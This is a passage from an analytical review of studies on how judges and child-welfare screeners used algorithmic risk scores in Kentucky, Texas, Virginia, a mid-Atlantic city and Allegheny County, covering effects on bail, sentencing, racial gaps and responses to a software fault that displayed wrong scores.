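Before the law, judges released Black and white defendants in the low- and moderate-risk groups without money bail at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants in these groups were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released this way. Albright estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap remained when she compared people with identical scores. It did not appear among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

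Black defendants had higher risk scores than white defendants on average, 6.4 compared with 5.3, mainly because more of them had missed court before or had past felony or violent convictions. If every judge had followed the recommendation based on these scores, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used the recommendation.

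*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, attributes racial disparities to Kentucky's risk assessment tools and suggests educating judges and perhaps overhauling the algorithm. A new algorithm could reduce the part of the gap that comes from different scores, but it would not by itself stop judges from overriding the same recommendation at different rates.

Much of the difference was between counties. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of both races. Their response was about four points smaller for every additional 10 percentage points in that share. Black defendants were therefore more likely to come before a judge who kept setting money bail.

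The reason those judges responded less is unclear. Albright suggests that they expected less protection from political criticism for leniency in places with more Black residents. The relationship stayed about the same size when she accounted for judges' race, sex and experience, their elections, their past rates of missed court and rearrest, and local crime. But it was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural. Judges in cities may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, such as different caseloads or closer press attention, and the data include too few judges to separate these explanations.

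Individual judges could also have overridden the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the racial gap in the recommendation's effect shrank from 8.0 points to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant. But the true gap could plausibly be anything from a nine-point disadvantage for Black defendants to a five-point advantage. The study shows that differences between judges explain most of the statewide gap, but it can't rule out unequal treatment by individual judges. Comparing defendants within the same county gave a similar result, with a remaining gap of 2.4 points that was also not statistically significant.

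Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. This is compatible with Albright's finding for two reasons. Albright measured money bail, while Stevenson measured detention, which a person can avoid by paying bail. Accounting for regional trends also removes the differences between places that produced most of Albright's gap. Like Albright, Stevenson found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient after the law. A policy can widen the racial gap across a state without changing it within any court, if the courts that follow the policy most closely have the fewest Black defendants.

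### Travis County, Texas

Travis County, which includes Austin, introduced its risk assessment policy on a single day. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked before and after that date. This is a regression discontinuity design like Albright's, except that the cut-off is a date instead of a risk score. People booked the day before the policy started should be much like people booked the day after, so an abrupt change in how they were treated probably comes from something that changed on that date.

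The policy increased the use of nonfinancial bond, the Texas equivalent of release without money bail, by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted beyond two months.

These figures are relative changes. In the same terms, Kentucky's four-point rise in release cut the share of defendants in jail by about 11%, from 37% to 33%, so the initial effects on detention were similar in the two places. The effects on bail differed. Kentucky's recommendation increased release without money bail by about half, changing the terms of release for many people who would have got out anyway. In Travis County, bond type changed much less, but detention fell almost as much in relative terms.

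The effect in Travis County also faded far sooner than the one in Kentucky. Kentucky's statewide law set an explicit default, which might have kept judges' attention for longer, but the two places differed in many other ways, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered.

Comparing people booked around a single date accounts well for slow trends in crime or policing, but it cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of anything else that began the same night, such as new paperwork or closer supervision of staff. The two-month limit makes this a serious concern. If officials paid unusual attention to release decisions while the procedure was new, detention would fall at first and then return to normal, even if the scores influenced no one.

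## Virginia sentencing and whether judges' departures improved on the score

Kentucky judges set aside many recommendations, but you can't tell from the court records whether they were right to. Two studies come closer to answering that. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, an economist, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges can weigh several aims. Three other economists studied bail in a city where the law allows judges to consider only one aim. Stevenson and Doleac circulated a draft in 2019 and published their study in 2024, and some of the results changed between the two versions.

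### A tick on the cover sheet

Virginia began using its score for nonviolent offenders statewide on July 1, 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total fell below the cutoff, they ticked a box on the cover sheet, just below the guideline sentence, to recommend an alternative punishment. Judges had to look through the later pages to find the score itself, which did not come with a probability of reoffending.

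Virginia judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. When the box recommending diversion was ticked, both diversion and the ordinary sentence counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without giving a written reason.

Youth counted heavily. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more past incarcerations as an adult added only nine.

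The score was a weak predictor. When comparing someone who was later convicted of a new felony with someone who was not, it ranked the first as riskier 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023). Their own machine-learning model, which used more information, reached 59.1%. A more sophisticated tool would therefore have helped little, partly because the eligible defendants were so alike.

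### How sentences changed

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the recommendation by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. Those just above it, who got no recommendation, received sentences about 1.75 months longer; the average sentence was 10.7 months. The margin of error for that difference runs from almost nothing to more than three months. In the 2019 draft, people just above the cutoff were also six percentage points more likely to be incarcerated.

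That comparison covers only people near the cutoff. For everyone else, the researchers needed to know how judges had treated similar people before the statewide launch. Six judicial circuits had piloted an earlier version of the tool, but records from the other courts contain no scores for that period. The researchers therefore used age, offence and criminal history to predict what each person's score would have been. After the launch, the link between predicted risk and sentence length became about a quarter stronger. In the draft, the researchers estimated that sentences rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by about 7% for the safest fifth.

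Moving jail time from safer to riskier people should reduce crime, at least while the riskier people are locked up. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac used about 64,600 cases to compare eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. Among eligible defendants, they estimate that incarceration rose by one percentage point, sentences by about 4%, and new felony convictions within three years by 0.8 percentage points. None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. For new convictions, the margin of error includes a fall of at most about 0.2 percentage points, from a starting rate of 19%.

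Incarceration didn't fall, even though the tool could only recommend leniency. The draft attributes this to judges also becoming harsher with defendants who had no recommendation. About 30% of defendants who appeared eligible never got a score, which officials said was more likely when a plea agreement fixed the sentence. The missing scores would shrink any effect on the whole group of apparently eligible defendants.

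Average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offences, even though the tool could only recommend longer sentences. People just above its first cutoff got sentences about 34% longer. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores made judges less afraid to be lenient, and several judges offered them the same theory. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar.

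The draft reported a statistically significant rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions. In the published version, the rise is slightly smaller and not significant in the main comparison, which uses four years of data, but it is significant with six or eight years. The draft also emphasised that judges used the score less over time, which the published abstract doesn't mention. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have found the score unhelpful, or they may have paid attention to it only while it was new and training sessions reminded them of it.

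### If judges had always followed the recommendation

In the draft's data, judges diverted 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if they had diverted all of them. Because diversion from prison could still mean some time in jail, the published appendix tries four versions:

| Low-risk, guidelines say jail | Low-risk, guidelines say prison | Everyone else | Change in incarceration | Approximate change in sentence length |
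|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | No incarceration | Actual sentence | −19.3 points | −40% |
| No incarceration | 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −7.3 points | −12% |
| No incarceration | 12 months in jail | Average for similar cases | +4.7 points | −20% |
| No incarceration | No incarceration | Average for similar cases | −7.3 points | −51% |

Incarceration rises in the third version, probably because the simulation sends everyone in a group of similar people to jail if the group's average is above zero. If nine of ten went to jail and one got probation, for example, the simulation sends all ten to jail. The other versions support the published conclusion that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration, but the size of the reduction depends mostly on what the state meant by diversion.

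The draft estimates that full compliance with the tool would have made defendants under 23 about 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. It gives two figures, 45% and 53%, for the increase in their relative sentence length. Judges prevented most of this harm by ignoring the score, and the tool actually raised young defendants' relative chance of incarceration by four percentage points and their relative sentence length by about 12%.

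The simulated effect on Black defendants was smaller, a relative increase in incarceration of 3.7 points. It shrank and was no longer statistically significant when diversion meant six or 12 months in jail for people facing prison. Black defendants also had higher scores on average, but judges had already been sentencing them more harshly, so following the score would have changed their sentences less.

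These simulations don't estimate crime, because the researchers thought it too speculative to guess what people in jail or prison would have done outside. The published abstract attributes the lack of detectable public-safety gains to judges' departures from the recommendations, but nobody has shown that full compliance would have produced such gains. In the draft, reoffending did not fall even in the courts that responded most to the score. Judges in those courts were also lenient with young defendants, however, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using the score.

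The draft found no evidence for another explanation, that jail made people more likely to reoffend and so cancelled out the benefit of locking up riskier defendants. People just above the cutoff, who got longer sentences, were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. The riskiest defendants, far above the cutoff, might have responded differently.

### Were judges wrong about the young?

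Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and women got sentences about 12% shorter than men.

One possible reason is that judges were correcting the score, perhaps because they knew that a particular 20-year-old was safer than the points implied. If so, a second estimate of risk should account for some of the difference, but adding the researchers' own estimate barely changed it. However, that estimate was only slightly more accurate than Virginia's, and a judge might know something that neither model included.

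Stevenson and Doleac think judges are lenient with young defendants because courts have traditionally shown the young mercy, not because judges misjudge their risk. In the draft, they also found that judges were more likely to divert women and people without jobs than others with the same score, which looks more like sympathy than a prediction of risk.

This is plausible, but sentencing records don't show what judges believed. Young people's sentences increased after the tool was introduced, which suggests that some of the earlier leniency came from underestimating risk, since a judge acting purely on principle would have had little reason to change. However, judges may instead have been deferring to the state.

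A judge's departure can be a bad one even if the judge had a different aim. At the same score and guideline sentence, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer. Details missing from the records may explain part of this gap, but the researchers' additional risk estimate did not.

### Grading bail judges at their own release rate

Overrides are easier to evaluate when judges have a single aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the researchers define as missing court or being arrested again.

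Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new crime, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. They also saw details of the charges and aggravating factors such as mental health, which the algorithm did not use, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

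An override may show only that a judge is stricter or more lenient than the people who wrote the policy. To separate that from skill, the researchers had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge, starting with the lowest scores. They then calculated:

difference = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released

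A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest but sets a different risk cutoff for release gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers estimated it from differences between judges, who saw similar mixes of defendants, as in the New York study. For people below a given score, they plotted the defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against the share that judge released, then fitted a line and extended it to 100% release. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extension was often short.

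By this method, the misconduct rate would be 13.8% if the court released everyone the tool recommended releasing, just over 80% of defendants. A judge who also released about 80% of defendants, but saw 17% of those released commit misconduct, would be doing about three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the 2025 journal version. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse, so the finding depends little on extending the line further.

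The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of error that spans about 41% to 97%.

The averages suggest why judges did so badly. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again, which is about 13 of every 100 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 15 of every 100 would have missed court or been arrested again. The 17 of every 100 who were jailed would therefore have added fewer than two cases, a rate of about 9%, which is lower than the 15.9% among those released. This calculation is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the estimate for releasing everyone would change the 9% by about six points.

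### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than other judges did, and for people with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a past job as a prosecutor did not reliably predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

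Angelova and colleagues think the difference comes from how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. They built a model to predict judges' decisions from only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed this model of their own behaviour, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The worse judges did less well than their model, as if the additional information had only made them inconsistent.

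The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors listed in the report. They were also more likely to become harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. They used money bail more, while the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling. In a survey, the worse judges placed more importance on race and other demographic facts, and the better judges on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

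These contrasts are only suggestive, because the researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would be in the better group.

### When judges want something the score leaves out

Bail judges might also have had aims the law did not allow, such as mercy for young people. If so, the 90% figure would still mean that they did badly by the legal standard, but not necessarily that they misjudged risk.

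Angelova and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison within groups of defendants, including age groups. If general leniency towards the young explained the result, judges should look better when compared with the algorithm on young defendants alone. The results were similar within these groups, and also for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests taken separately. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

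Judges in this city usually decided from the written report before the hearing, so they could seldom have acted on something no record contains, such as a sick child at home. Most of these overrides were therefore probably mistakes about risk.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to Virginia. A sentencing judge may also consider blame, punishment and the chance of reform, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes departures hard to grade. A new felony by a young person on probation doesn't prove that the judge misjudged the risk. The Virginia study can identify who gained and who lost from judges' departures, but it doesn't estimate how much additional crime resulted from leniency towards the young. Deciding whether that leniency was justified would require such an estimate, along with a judgment about how much crime is acceptable to keep a young person out of prison.

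## Hotline screening in Allegheny County before and after the score

Researchers can check a bail judge's releases against missed court dates and new arrests. A hotline has no comparable record of which families needed a visit, so evaluations of the AFST rely mostly on what the child-welfare agency did after the call. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University carried out two of these evaluations. The first, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in 2019, covers the original version of the score. The second, from 2023, covers the later version.

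### The first version of the score

The first evaluation compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It covered only discretionary referrals and left out the tool's first four months. At first the software scored a call only if a child on it already appeared in county records. Many newborns did not, even if their parents had long histories in those records. The county soon dropped that restriction.

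The screeners' role also changed when the tool launched. Before, they mainly gathered information for a supervisor, who then decided; afterward, they had a larger role in recommending what to do. The results therefore reflect the combined effects of the score, this change and the new field-screen rule.

The evaluators defined accuracy by what happened after the call:

| Staff decision | What followed | Counted as |
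|---|---|---|
| Screen in | The agency took further action | Accurate |
| Screen in | No further action, but another referral within 60 days | Accurate |
| Screen in | No further action and no referral within 60 days | Inaccurate |
| Screen out | Another referral within 60 days | Inaccurate |
| Screen out | No referral within 60 days | Accurate |

After adjustment for changes in the families referred, the share of screen-ins that counted as accurate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Allowing for the margin of error, the increase was between about one and five percentage points. Almost all of it was among white children. The share of screen-outs that counted as accurate fell from 84.7% to 83.5%, which could be due to chance. The drop was largest among children aged four to six, whose homes staff no longer had to visit before closing a referral.

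In their summary, the evaluators list children under four among the groups with the largest or longest-lasting gains in screen-in accuracy, but their adjusted estimate is that accuracy for that group fell by 0.1 points. The clearest gains were among children aged seven and over.

Whether the improvement lasted depends on what would have happened without the tool. At the launch, accuracy jumped about ten percentage points above its earlier trend, then declined by about half a point a month. By a rough calculation, it fell from just over 50% in December 2016 to about 44% by March 2018, barely above the average before the tool. The evaluators still count this as a lasting gain because accuracy had been declining before the launch and might have kept falling, but that earlier decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

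The same difficulty affects the results on workload. Staff screened in 48% of referred children before the tool and 46% afterward, so investigations became slightly less common. But the rate had been falling by almost half a percentage point a month, and it levelled off after the launch. The evaluators conclude that the tool and the new policies halted the decline. It seems a lot to assume that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same pace, since staff would then have been screening in only about 35% of children by May 2018. A software fault later gave other researchers a different way to measure the change in screen-ins.

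The county had also wanted more consistent decisions. The evaluators tested this with the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the launch. They found no significant change in how much the screeners' results varied, but with only 11 people, the test could have detected only a large change.

The 11 regulars and the remaining staff both started out screening in 48% of children. The regulars' rate rose to 53%, while the rate for everyone else fell to 36%. The overall average stayed stable despite this 17-point gap. These figures don't account for differences in the calls each group took, so they don't prove that the two groups would have treated the same family differently.

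### Why agency action is a weak test of accuracy

"Further action" meant that the agency accepted the family for services, reopened an old case or attached the referral to an open one. The agency makes all of these decisions itself, and like removal from home, they usually follow an investigation. If staff investigate only one of two families with the same problems, that family may receive services simply because somebody visited, so further action doesn't show that the investigation was necessary.

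The measure can also count a useful investigation as a mistake. If a caseworker's visit prompts a parent to fix a dangerous heater and nobody calls again, the investigation counts as inaccurate. It would count as accurate if a neighbour called again the next month, though the same call would count against a decision to screen the family out.

Families with open cases create another problem, because a new referral about one of them counts as accurate once staff screen it in and attach it to the case. The AFST draws on a family's past contact with the agency, so it could raise measured accuracy by steering staff towards families that already had open cases.

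The accuracy rate can rise without staff finding more families who need help. Multiplying the adjusted screen-in rate by the adjusted accuracy rate gives about 21 accurate screen-ins for every 100 referred children, both before and after the launch. The number of inaccurate screen-ins fell from about 27 to 24. The evaluators' estimate of 24 more accurate screen-ins a month assumes that the number of investigations stayed the same.

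Fewer fruitless investigations would still benefit families, and choosing which ones to drop takes skill. But the county could have had much the same result by becoming slightly more reluctant to investigate, if staff dropped the weakest cases first. That would also explain why screen-outs became a little less accurate, since some of the newly closed referrals would have been more serious than those staff usually screened out.

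### The later version

In the second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared referrals from the same period before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016, with referrals from October 27, 2019, onward, after the county had revised the later version's rules. Their records ran to March 2021, so they could follow each child for 180 days. They treated referrals within 14 days of each other as one episode, because one decision can affect the next.

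This comparison is harder to interpret than the first because more than three years separate the two periods and the pandemic began in the middle of the second. When schools closed, teachers had fewer chances to notice and report problems. The evaluators adjusted for the pandemic months but acknowledge that this can't remove all of the pandemic's effects.

They therefore added a second comparison, with referrals that the county must investigate whatever the score. If outcomes changed for both kinds of referral, something besides the score probably caused at least some of the change.

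Screen-ins of discretionary referrals rose by about two percentage points overall. They rose substantially for children under the High-Risk Protocol and fell in every lower-risk group, which is what the county wanted the tool to do. Later outcomes were more mixed:

| Change from the period before the tool, in percentage points | Discretionary, screened in | Discretionary, screened out | Mandatory investigation |
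|---|---|---|---|
| Agency accepted the family for services | −8.0 | Not applicable | −3.8 |
| Any new referral within 180 days | −1.2 | −1.4 | No significant change |
| New referral that staff screened in | +3.8 | −2.8 | Rose by nearly as much as for discretionary screen-ins |
| New referral that led to services | +2.8 | −2.7 | No significant change |
| Removal from home within 180 days | −2.7 | Too rare to analyse | −1.5 |

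The first row would look like a failure by the main standard of the 2019 evaluation, because a smaller share of investigations led to services even though staff were investigating higher-risk families than before. But services also became less common after mandatory investigations, and the relative declines were similar, at 20% and 18%. The agency had probably become less inclined to open cases in general. This illustrates why its decisions to open cases are a poor measure of whether an investigation was needed.

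Removals followed a similar pattern, falling by about a third after both kinds of investigation, so there is little reason in these figures to credit the score with the decline. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution against simply subtracting one column from the other, because the tool could also have affected later decisions about mandatory cases.

The clearest sign of better sorting is that families whose referrals staff screened out were less likely to be the subject of another call, and less likely to need services after one. As far as later referrals can show, staff do not seem to have raised the investigation rate for flagged children by overlooking danger to other children.

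The results for screened-in families are harder to interpret. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince expected further investigations and services to become less common if the earlier ones were helping, but both became more common. They interpret this as evidence that staff had identified families with continuing problems. That may be right, but then either a rise or a fall could have been taken as evidence that the tool worked. The score also directly affects later decisions, since a family flagged on the first call is likely to be flagged again on the next.

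The evaluators averaged the later version's effects over the whole period and didn't test whether they faded, so a strong early response that faded could produce the same estimate as a steady one. But more than three years after the first score appeared, staff were treating high- and low-risk referrals differently, whereas the effects in Travis County's courts lasted only two months. The default to investigate high-risk families may have helped the effects last, because it kept applying after the score was no longer new.

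### Scores used during investigations

Some agencies use risk models later in the process, when an investigator is deciding whether maltreatment took place. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states that adopted such tools between 2016 and 2019. All but five used the same product, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates each child's chance of another confirmed case within 12 months and flags those above 50%. A caseworker then usually reviews the evidence in more depth, and a supervisor reviews the file separately.

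Eiermann had records of more than a million investigations. He matched those from the year after a county adopted a tool with those from the year before, by county, the child's race and sex, the type of alleged maltreatment and the history of confirmed cases. He left out counties that never adopted a tool because they differed in too many ways to serve as a control group, so the differences he found may partly reflect other changes over the same period.

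After the county adopted the score, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points. Nationally, investigators confirm about one case in five, so this is a relative decline of roughly 4%. The decline was statistically significant for Black and Hispanic children but not for white children, although the estimates for the three groups were fairly close.

Eiermann reports that the decline in confirmations was concentrated among lower-risk children. He couldn't get the products' own scores, so he built a substitute and divided children into ten risk groups. Confirmations fell by 1.3 points in the second-lowest group and rose by 2.1 points in the highest. The rise in the highest group is consistent with closer review of flagged children. The evidence that the overall decline came from lower-risk children is weaker, because the ten estimates average to a slight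 increase. He matched children separately within each group, which may explain some of the difference between that average and the overall decline.

These tools were meant to prevent repeated maltreatment, but there is no sign that they did. The chance of another confirmed case within a year rose by 1.3 percentage points. Eiermann advises caution in attributing this rise to the tools, partly because of results from a test that used a false adoption date, but none of his checks showed a decline.

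A confirmation is also an agency decision. If a flag makes a supervisor look harder, investigators may confirm maltreatment they would otherwise have missed, or they may interpret ambiguous evidence more harshly. Confirmations would rise either way, and Eiermann's records don't show which happened.

### Morning and afternoon teams in a western county

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) tried to avoid the weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons. They studied a large, unnamed county in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021. Vaithianathan also helped develop the AFST.

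In this county, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers screen each referral together in about 15 minutes. They can close a referral, send it to an informal family assessment or order a formal investigation. A formal finding of maltreatment usually puts the person responsible on a state registry, which can bar them from some jobs. The score runs from 1 to 20, like Allegheny's, and predicts removal within two years without taking the current allegation into account.

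Because of a technical limitation, the county's software could show the score to morning teams but not to afternoon teams. If similar referrals reached both, the afternoon teams would be a natural comparison group. The average score was 11 in both sessions, but the mix of callers and allegations differed somewhat. Morning teams also screened in 48% of children, compared with 37% for afternoon teams.

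The time records were too unreliable to show which session handled each referral before the launch, so they can't be used to check whether mornings had always been stricter. The draft describes a comparison of the two sessions before and after the launch, but according to its limitations section, this comparison was impossible. Supervisors could also choose whether to consult the score, and may have consulted it for particular kinds of cases.

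Subject to those limits, using the tool had no clear effect on the overall screen-in rate. With controls for the supervisor and for the date and details of the referral, the screen-in rate with the tool was about nine percentage points lower for families labelled low risk, and lower by about the same amount for those labelled medium risk. The rate did not clearly change for the high-risk groups. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects faded after the early months, even though teams used the tool more over time.

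They also conclude that the tool moved lower-risk families towards informal assessments, but their most thoroughly adjusted estimates don't support this well. For families in the very-low-risk group, using the tool was associated with a six-point increase in formal investigations and an eight-point decrease in informal assessments. The results for repeat referrals over two years also conflict, with one comparison showing fewer when teams used the tool and another showing more.

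The county deliberately attached no recommended action to the score, but the screen also showed a label, from very low to very high risk, and a colour, from green to red. Teams might have treated a red label as advice to investigate. To separate the effect of the label from that of the risk itself, Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below each of the four boundaries between labels, much as Albright did with Kentucky's cut-offs.

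At most boundaries, the label made no difference. Moving from high to very high risk, where orange turns to red, increased both screen-ins and formal investigations. Moving from very low to low risk reduced screen-ins, although a higher risk label should increase them, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The effects were modest and much less consistent than those of Kentucky's recommendation. A Kentucky judge had to give a reason for setting aside a default written into law, while a screening team could ignore the colour without explanation.

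## What call screeners did when the displayed score was wrong

A screener who investigates a high-scoring family may be following the score, or may have reached the same view from the call and the family's records. A software fault in Allegheny County helps distinguish these explanations. In the first 17 months after the AFST went live, the fault often showed staff a different score from the one the model should have given. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have repeated its errors.

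The county discovered the fault some time after the launch and made it public. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied its effects in 2020, and the same three researchers reanalysed them in a 2022 working paper on SSRN. Both times they found that staff did not follow wrong scores blindly. In 2020 they emphasised that staff often overrode wrong flags, but in 2022 they saw a hint that staff had followed them.

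### Zeros in place of records

To score a call, the software looked up the family's history in the county's databases. Sometimes the lookup returned zero when the records contained a different value. For example, the model could receive a count of zero jail bookings for a father who had several. The researchers compared the score that staff saw (the shown score) with one recalculated later from corrected inputs (the assessed score).

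Some of the differences arose because the county's information about the adults involved, including which of them was the suspected perpetrator, changed as a case developed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

The reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 10,946 referrals from after the launch. The displayed score was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and correct for 22%. Most errors were small, and about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. Scores were too low more often than too high, probably because most of the model's inputs record past trouble, so a missing entry usually makes a family look safer.

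The fault affected the mandatory screen-in flag more, because a one-point error could push a placement score below the cut-off of 18.

| Referrals after the launch | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified for the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Did not qualify | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the referrals that qualified for the flag lacked it, but only 41 of the 932 flags that staff saw were wrong. The fault therefore provides plenty of evidence about how staff handled missing flags and very little about how they handled mistaken ones.

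### Whether staff responded to the tool at all

The researchers first checked that decisions had changed after the launch, because a score can't mislead people who ignore it. They compared referrals from before the launch (January 2015 to July 2016) with referrals from after it (August 2016 to December 2017). They left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate, referrals about families already under investigation, and calls with no score. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so they could not work out which scores staff would have seen before the launch. Instead, they sorted the referrals from both periods by assessed score.

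In the 2020 analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 58% of qualifying referrals before the launch and 71% afterward. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, so staff were investigating fewer of the families at low or moderate risk.

The new field-screen rule and the screeners' larger role arrived with the tool, yet the researchers credit the tool with this shift partly because they saw no sign of a policy change at the time. A gradual trend is a less likely explanation, because the reanalysis found similar screen-in rates at each score in 2015 and in the first seven months of 2016.

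The flag probably doesn't explain most of the rise, since most qualifying referrals never displayed it. In the reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in qualifying referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Many of these families still had a high displayed score, which may have been enough to prompt an investigation. The researchers also suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

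### Families with the same shown score

The simplest way to test whether call screeners followed the score blindly is to compare referrals that displayed similar scores, some correct and some wrong. If screeners relied only on the displayed score, they would screen in the same share of both groups.

Call screeners did not simply follow the displayed score when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that, among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Staff also screened in around 30% of referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were lowest. Among referrals that qualified for a flag, staff were about as likely to screen in a case when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

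The outcomes of the investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for their decisions. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 band, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff distinguished less between wrong and correct scores when the wrong score was too high. Except in the highest band, they screened in families with overestimated scores about as often as families correctly given similar scores. A family that should have scored 6 but was shown as a 13 was therefore about as likely to be investigated as a family that really scored 13. This is some evidence that high scores influenced staff even when the scores were wrong, although the researchers mainly concluded in 2020 that staff could recognise and correct errors.

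### Why 57% supports two readings

Staff screened in 66% of all referrals that displayed the "mandatory screen-in" flag, so supervisors approved closing the other 34%. When the flag was displayed by mistake, staff screened in 57% of referrals.

Staff screened in 57% of calls that were flagged because of a miscalculated score, compared with 66% of calls that were flagged correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) concluded that staff were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, and these overrides corrected the error. But 57% is still higher than the overall screen-in rate of about 45%, which suggests that mistaken flags led staff to open investigations they would not otherwise have opened.

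Staff can partly distinguish wrong flags from right ones and still be influenced by the wrong ones. Suppose they would investigate 45 of every 100 wrongly flagged families if no flag appeared, but 57 when they see the flag. Suppose they would also investigate 66 of every 100 correctly flagged families. They would then investigate wrongly flagged families less often than correctly flagged ones, but the wrong flags would still cause 12 extra investigations for every 100 wrongly flagged families.

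The comparison with correctly flagged families shows whether staff treated wrong flags differently, but not whether they resisted those flags enough, because correctly flagged families are riskier on average and their calls probably sound worse. Measuring automation bias requires comparing wrongly flagged families with similar families who had no flag. The overall rate of 45% is a crude substitute for the rate among those similar families, since it includes families at every level of risk.

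There are also too few wrong flags to tell whether the 57% differs from the 45% or the 66%. If the 57% comes from about 41 referrals, as in the reanalysis, its margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 72%, which includes both other figures.

The two analyses also start from different base rates:

| | 2020 analysis | 2022 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 11,802 | 23,626 |
| Overall screen-in rate | About 45% before and after | 63% before, 57% after |
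| Screen-in rate for qualifying referrals | 58% before, 71% after | 65% before, 77% after |
| Share of investigated referrals accepted for services | 18% before, 21% after | 14% before, 17% after |

The researchers describe nearly the same exclusions in both papers, so the reason for the gap in overall rates isn't clear. The 57% from the first analysis can't sensibly be compared with a base rate from the second. The increase for qualifying referrals is more reliable because it is similar in both, at 13 and 12 percentage points.

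### Families with the same assessed score

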